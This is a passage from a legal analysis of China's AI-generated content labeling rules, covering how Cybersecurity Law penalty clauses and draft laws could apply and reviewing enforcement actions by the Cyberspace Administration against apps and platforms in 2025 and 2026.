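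The six-month record-keeping requirement in the Labeling Measures resembles Article 23 of the CSL, which requires operators to keep network logs for at least six months. The drafters may well have borrowed the period, especially since the measures require providers to keep the records "in accordance with law". But the CSL logs cover network operation and security incidents, while the labeling logs record who received an unlabeled file, so the shared period is only weak evidence that the labeling requirement comes from Article 23.

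Article 50 of the CSL, which covers app download services, has the weakest connection to the labeling rules. It applies only once a service knows of malicious programs or prohibited information. App stores check for labeling before they list an app, whether or not they suspect anything, and an app that generates pictures is neither malicious nor prohibited. Article 13 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions is a much more likely source of this check.

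### Drafts that would put labeling into a law

A cybercrime bill would give labeling a direct basis in a law for the first time in this chain of texts. The Ministry of Public Security published the 68-article draft on 31 January 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *China cybercrime bill entrenches censorship surveillance* (2026), which criticized the bill for expanding police powers without meaningful oversight. Article 41 would require internet information services and makers of smart mobile devices to detect AI-generated content and, if it is unlabeled, to remove it, take similar action or add a label.

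Under Article 60 of the draft, a company that failed in this duty could face a fine of RMB 50,000 to 500,000. In serious cases, the fine could rise to RMB 5 million, and authorities could also suspend the company's business or revoke its license.

In some respects, Article 41 is stricter than the current rules. It covers phone makers, which the Labeling Measures do not mention, and it allows removal where the measures require only a notice. But it does not require image generators to label their output when they create it, or users to declare AI content they post. Those duties would still rest on the existing rules. The ministry's explanatory note describes the bill's identity checks as building on the CSL, but it does not mention AI labels.

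The bill could also strengthen the national standard. Article 34 would leave the specific requirements for preventing cybercrime to laws, administrative regulations and the mandatory requirements of national standards. It does not list departmental rules or normative documents. GB 45438-2025 might therefore supply the details of a label under Article 41 more easily than the Labeling Measures could, though the draft names neither.

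The draft Anti-Cyberbullying Law, which the CAC released on 29 July 2026, would put a labeling duty into a law but leave its content to other rules, presumably including the Labeling Measures. Kenneth Zhou of the law firm JunHe explains in Conventus Law (2026) that Article 13 would require network service providers to label AI content "in accordance with the relevant state regulations" to make it easier to trace. Caixin's *China Drafts Sweeping Anti-Cyberbullying Law, Targets Tech Platforms* (2026) links the draft's heavy fines to platforms' failure to police abuse, not to missing labels. Public comments closed on 28 August, and the draft is in line with the legislature's 2026 work plan, according to CMS's *China releases draft law on anti-cyberviolence for public comment* (2026).

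Other recent texts do not give the labeling duty a higher legal rank. The State Council's Regulation on Network Data Security, an administrative regulation in force since January 2025, has an article on generative AI, but it covers the security of training data. The interim measures on companion chatbots, in force since July 2026, require labels but are also ministry-level rules. Commenting on the draft of those measures, Jia Weiheng and Long Jiwei (2026) of the law firm Han Kun noted that China had no dedicated AI law, so regulators had to rely on other basic laws.

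A general AI law could eventually fill that gap. In China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), the legal scholars Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin describe an approach that starts with rules for particular sectors and adds a comprehensive law when conditions allow. They recommend moving the rules on algorithm registration, transparency and security assessment into higher-ranking legislation "when appropriate" over the next three to five years. Labeling could count as a form of transparency, but they do not mention it by name.

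## What penalties does the Cybersecurity Law supply, and how have regulators used them?

Neither the Generative AI Measures nor the Labeling Measures sets a fine, so regulators who want to fine a company must use other rules, including the Cybersecurity Law (CSL). Since January 2026, the CSL has allowed fines of up to RMB 10 million for the most serious violations.

### The penalty clauses

Article 21 of the Generative AI Measures requires regulators to penalize providers under the CSL, the three other laws that Article 1 cites, and other laws and administrative regulations. The article's own sanctions apply only where these are "silent", in AGORA's translation. Regulators can then warn a provider, criticize it publicly or order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If it refuses, or the circumstances are serious, they order it to suspend the service.

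The April 2023 draft added a fine of RMB 10,000 to 100,000 for refusal to make corrections or for serious cases, and let regulators shut down a service permanently. The agencies removed both from the final text but kept suspension. This is a little odd legally, since a departmental rule may create a modest fine where no law covers the matter, but may not create a suspension of business. The agencies could answer that the suspension is a corrective measure that lasts only until the provider complies.

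Article 13 of the Labeling Measures only refers regulators to penalties in other texts. Norton Rose Fulbright's *China's proposed AI labelling regulations* reports that the draft did much the same. The three departmental rules that created the labeling duty are the obvious places to look for penalties, but their penalty provisions differ.

Article 22 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions also refers regulators to laws and administrative regulations for penalties, and calls for heavier ones where the consequences are serious. For breaches of the Generative AI Measures, regulators again rely on Article 21, which provides for warnings and orders. Article 31 of the Algorithm Provisions does include a fine. It applies to several breaches, including a provider's failure to label synthetic content that it finds unlabeled. If no law or administrative regulation covers the breach, regulators start with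 a warning, public criticism or a correction order. If the provider refuses to correct the breach, or the circumstances are serious, they suspend its information updates and fine it RMB 10,000 to 100,000.

Regulators could therefore fine a platform that knows a picture is AI-generated and defies an order to label it, even without the CSL. It is less clear whether the same fine applies to the provider of an image generator that never labels its output, because the duty begins when a provider discovers unlabeled content.

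### The fines in the Cybersecurity Law

Four of the CSL's penalty articles could matter to an ordinary AI company. The table gives the amounts for companies, in RMB, from CSET's translation.

| CSL article (old number) | Breach | First step | After refusal, harm or serious circumstances | Gravest consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 (59) | Neglecting basic security or incident response | Warning, possible fine of 10,000–50,000 | 50,000–500,000 | 500,000–10 million |
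| 62 (60) | Malicious programs, unremedied security defects, ending maintenance early | Warning | 50,000–500,000 | 500,000–10 million, but not for ending maintenance early |
| 64 (61) | Failing to check users' identities | Correction order | 50,000–500,000, possible closure | No further step |
| 69 (68) | Leaving prohibited content online | Warning and public criticism, possible fine of 50,000–500,000 | 500,000–2 million, possible closure | 2–10 million, with suspension, closure or loss of license |

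The 2025 amendment increased the penalties in Article 69 for companies that fail to remove prohibited content. Under the original law, such a company faced a correction order, a warning and the confiscation of any illegal gains. Regulators could fine it RMB 100,000 to 500,000 only if it refused to comply or the circumstances were serious. They can now impose a fine in that range for a first failure, and the maximum fine has risen to RMB 10 million.

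The fines on responsible managers and staff rose too, from an old range of RMB 10,000 to 100,000. Article 69 now sets them at RMB 50,000 to 200,000 at the second step and RMB 200,000 to 1 million at the third. The first step carries no fine on individuals. In Jin Xin's People's Daily report *新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* (2026), the law professor Zhao Peng said the new third step helps regulators distinguish violations by severity.

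The new Article 73 softens this by applying the leniency rules of the Law on Administrative Penalty to breaches of the CSL, so regulators can reduce or waive a penalty. Under those rules, a company that commits a minor breach, corrects it promptly and causes no harm should receive no penalty. A provider that quickly deletes a prohibited answer therefore has a good argument against a fine, even though Article 69 now permits one at the first step.

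Under Article 71, which contains no amounts itself, other laws and administrative regulations set the penalties for two kinds of breach relevant to AI services: publishing or transmitting prohibited content, and infringing people's rights over their personal information. For the second kind, the original CSL set fines of up to ten times the illegal gains or, where there were none, up to RMB 1 million. Penalties for these infringements now come mostly from the PIPL.

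### Prohibited output left online

Suppose a chatbot writes an obscene story, the user posts it in the app's public gallery, and the provider finds it but leaves it there. The provider has breached Article 14 of the Generative AI Measures, and Article 21 of the Measures refers the regulator to the CSL for penalties. Because a user published the story, the provider has also breached Article 49 of the CSL, and Article 69 sets the fine.

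If the story stays in a private chat, Article 49 may not apply, but the regulator can still use Article 52 to order the provider to delete it. A company that ignores such an order faces the same fines under Article 69.

The provider's responsibility as a content producer, under Article 9 of the Generative AI Measures, might also change the penalty. A regulator who took that role literally could say that the provider itself transmitted the obscene story. Article 71 would then apply, and the penalties would come from other laws. Article 69 fits better if the complaint is that the provider knew about the story and did nothing.

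Neither article sets a penalty for failing to retrain the model. If a provider deletes the story but the model can still generate it, regulators can probably use only the warnings, orders and suspension in Article 21 of the Generative AI Measures.

In its campaign against the misuse of AI, the CAC has held services responsible for generated text. A CAC notice of 2 September 2026 describes several platforms whose AI agents had cover images, profiles and "generated dialogue" containing obscene material or other material harmful to minors. Services that refused to correct this faced warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure. Those sanctions resemble the ones in Article 69, but the CAC cited no law for them and did not say how many services it had fined. The notice is some evidence for the wide reading of Article 49, though users may well have published the covers and profiles.

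### A harmless picture without a label

Suppose an image generator produces a picture of a mountain lake with no label of any kind. The company has broken a binding rule, because the Deep Synthesis Provisions require at least a hidden mark, but none of the CSL's fines seems to fit.

The Cybersecurity Law's penalties are hard to apply to a harmless AI-generated image, such as a picture of a lake, that lacks a required label. Article 69 applies to content that laws or administrative regulations prohibit, and none prohibits such a picture. Article 64 concerns users' identities. Article 61 punishes breaches of the basic security duties in Article 23. Those duties include "other obligations", but only ones prescribed by laws and administrative regulations, and the labeling duty comes from departmental rules. Article 11 sets a general duty to keep services secure and prevent crime, but the law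 attaches no penalty to it.

Article 62 comes closest to penalizing a failure to meet a mandatory national standard, because it punishes breaches of Article 24, which covers those standards. But it applies only if the company has also installed malicious programs, failed to deal with security defects, vulnerabilities "or other risks", or ended security maintenance without authorization.

The phrase "other risks" seems a weak basis for covering missing labels, because it follows "security defects" and "vulnerabilities", and an unlabeled image of a lake does not endanger networks or their data. A regulator could still argue that a company that knew its labels did not work and did not fix them had failed to remedy a risk in its service. The argument would be stronger for a voice-cloning tool used for fraud, although even there the danger comes from how people use the recordings.

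This reading is an inference from the wording of the law. Zhao's comments in People's Daily are about how operators manage information security, and do not establish what Article 62 covers. If the reading is right, the company could still receive a warning, a correction order or a suspension under the Generative AI Measures, and perhaps the small fine in the Algorithm Provisions.

### What regulators have done

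Much of the reported enforcement has involved removing content and penalizing user accounts. In February 2026, the authorities announced that they had penalized 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items in a campaign over unlabeled AI content, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026). A broader campaign, whose targets included poor labeling, began in April. Its first stage dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, the CAC reported in July 2026. The second stage dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps and removed over 5.61 million items, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). These totals do not show how many companies were formally penalized, or under which law.

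Cases against particular services are more informative.

| Case | Breach | Texts named | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A batch of apps, November 2025 | Missing labels and checks | Labeling Measures | Summons, correction deadline, removal or shutdown |
| Three ByteDance products, April 2026 | Ineffective labeling | CSL, Generative AI Measures, Labeling Measures | Summons, correction order, warning, action against staff |
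| Sichuan mini-program, September 2026 | Missing labels, no security assessment | Deep Synthesis Provisions, Labeling Measures, 2018 security assessment provisions | Order to take it offline |
| Two Jiangsu websites, September 2026 | No security assessment | Generative AI Measures, 2018 security assessment provisions | Correction order, warning, action against staff |
| Beijing app, reported January 2026 | Excessive collection of personal information | CSL, PIPL | Correction order, warning, fine |

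The November 2025 action came less than three months after the Labeling Measures took effect. According to Bird & Bird's *China TMT*, some generators had left out visible labels or put incomplete information in the metadata. It also reports that some platforms did not check for hidden labels, did not put a notice beside AI content, or gave users no way to declare it. Regulators summoned the operators, set deadlines and removed the apps from stores or shut them down, as MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025) also reported. Bird & Bird's account mentions only the Labeling Measures, which cannot create penalties.

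The CAC invoked the CSL on 28 April 2026, when it announced action against three ByteDance products, Jianying (a video editor), Maoxiang (a character-chat app) and Jimeng AI (an image and video generator). *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) reports that they broke the CSL and both sets of AI rules by failing to label AI content effectively. TechNode names the same three texts. The CAC did not cite a specific article of the CSL, judging by the English version of its announcement in GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026).

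This is the best evidence that the CAC regards missing labels as a breach of the CSL, but much weaker evidence that the CSL's fines apply to them. A service can breach the duty in Article 24 to meet national standards without committing any of the three acts that Article 62 punishes, so the CAC could consistently cite the law even if it could not fine the service under it. Article 21 of the Generative AI Measures could have been the basis for all the reported warnings and correction orders. Article 58 of the CSL (formerly Article 56) lets provincial or higher authorities summon a network operator's head, but only over a significant security risk or a security incident.

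It is also unclear what happened to ByteDance's staff. Jiang wrote of "strict penalties on responsible personnel", TechNode described stricter accountability, and Reuters noted that the regulator gave no details. Under the CSL, fines on individuals normally accompany the heavier penalties, and no report mentions a fine on the company. It therefore seems more likely that ByteDance disciplined the staff itself, though the reports do not rule out an official penalty.

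The CAC's notice of 15 September 2026 lists two AI cases alongside eight others on security and personal data. In Sichuan, a company ran a mini-program, a small app inside WeChat, that offered AI chat and image generation. It added no hidden labels and no visible ones, even to exported files, and had not met the security assessment requirements. Regulators ordered it to take the program offline. In Jiangsu, a company ran two websites as an "API relay station", passing users' questions to several companies' models through their programming interfaces. It had not carried out a security assessment, so regulators warned it and ordered it to make corrections.

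The CAC named the CSL in the first five cases and reported fines in four of them, but it did neither in the two AI cases. In one of those five, a Shanghai company kept a weak administrator password for years until attackers planted malicious code on its website. In another, a departing employee of a Beijing company hid a malicious program in the company's app. Articles 61 and 62 describe failures of this kind.

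The contrast supports the narrow reading of the CSL's fines, but the CAC ended its list of legal texts in every case with "等" (roughly "and others"), so it may have relied on laws it did not name. It also cited no article numbers for any of the ten. Still, the Jiangsu sanctions match Article 21 of the Generative AI Measures almost exactly, as one would expect if the CAC thought the higher laws did not address security assessments for such services.

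The legal basis for the Sichuan order is harder to identify. The CAC said the program posed a "content security risk", so the order may rest on Article 21 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which lets regulators demand the suspension of services that pose a considerable information security risk. But taking a whole program offline goes further than pausing new registrations, one of the article's examples. Losing its only product may also cost a small company more than many of the fines in the CSL.

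Regulators have fined a company over an app with AI features when the breach concerned personal information. Jin describes a Beijing company whose app collected data on which other apps people installed and removed, even when it was not in use. The app also sought unnecessary access to storage when people used features such as uploading an AI avatar. The CAC found that the company had breached the CSL and the PIPL, and the company received a warning and a fine of an undisclosed amount.

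Jin's report appeared in the first days of January 2026, so regulators almost certainly decided the case under the old CSL. Old Article 64 allowed an immediate fine for such breaches, while the PIPL generally allows one only after a refusal to correct or in serious circumstances. Regulators may therefore have imposed the fine under the CSL. Article 71 now refers such cases to other laws. The September notice is consistent with that change, since the CAC named the PIPL but not the CSL in its three cases on excessive or unlawful collection of personal information.
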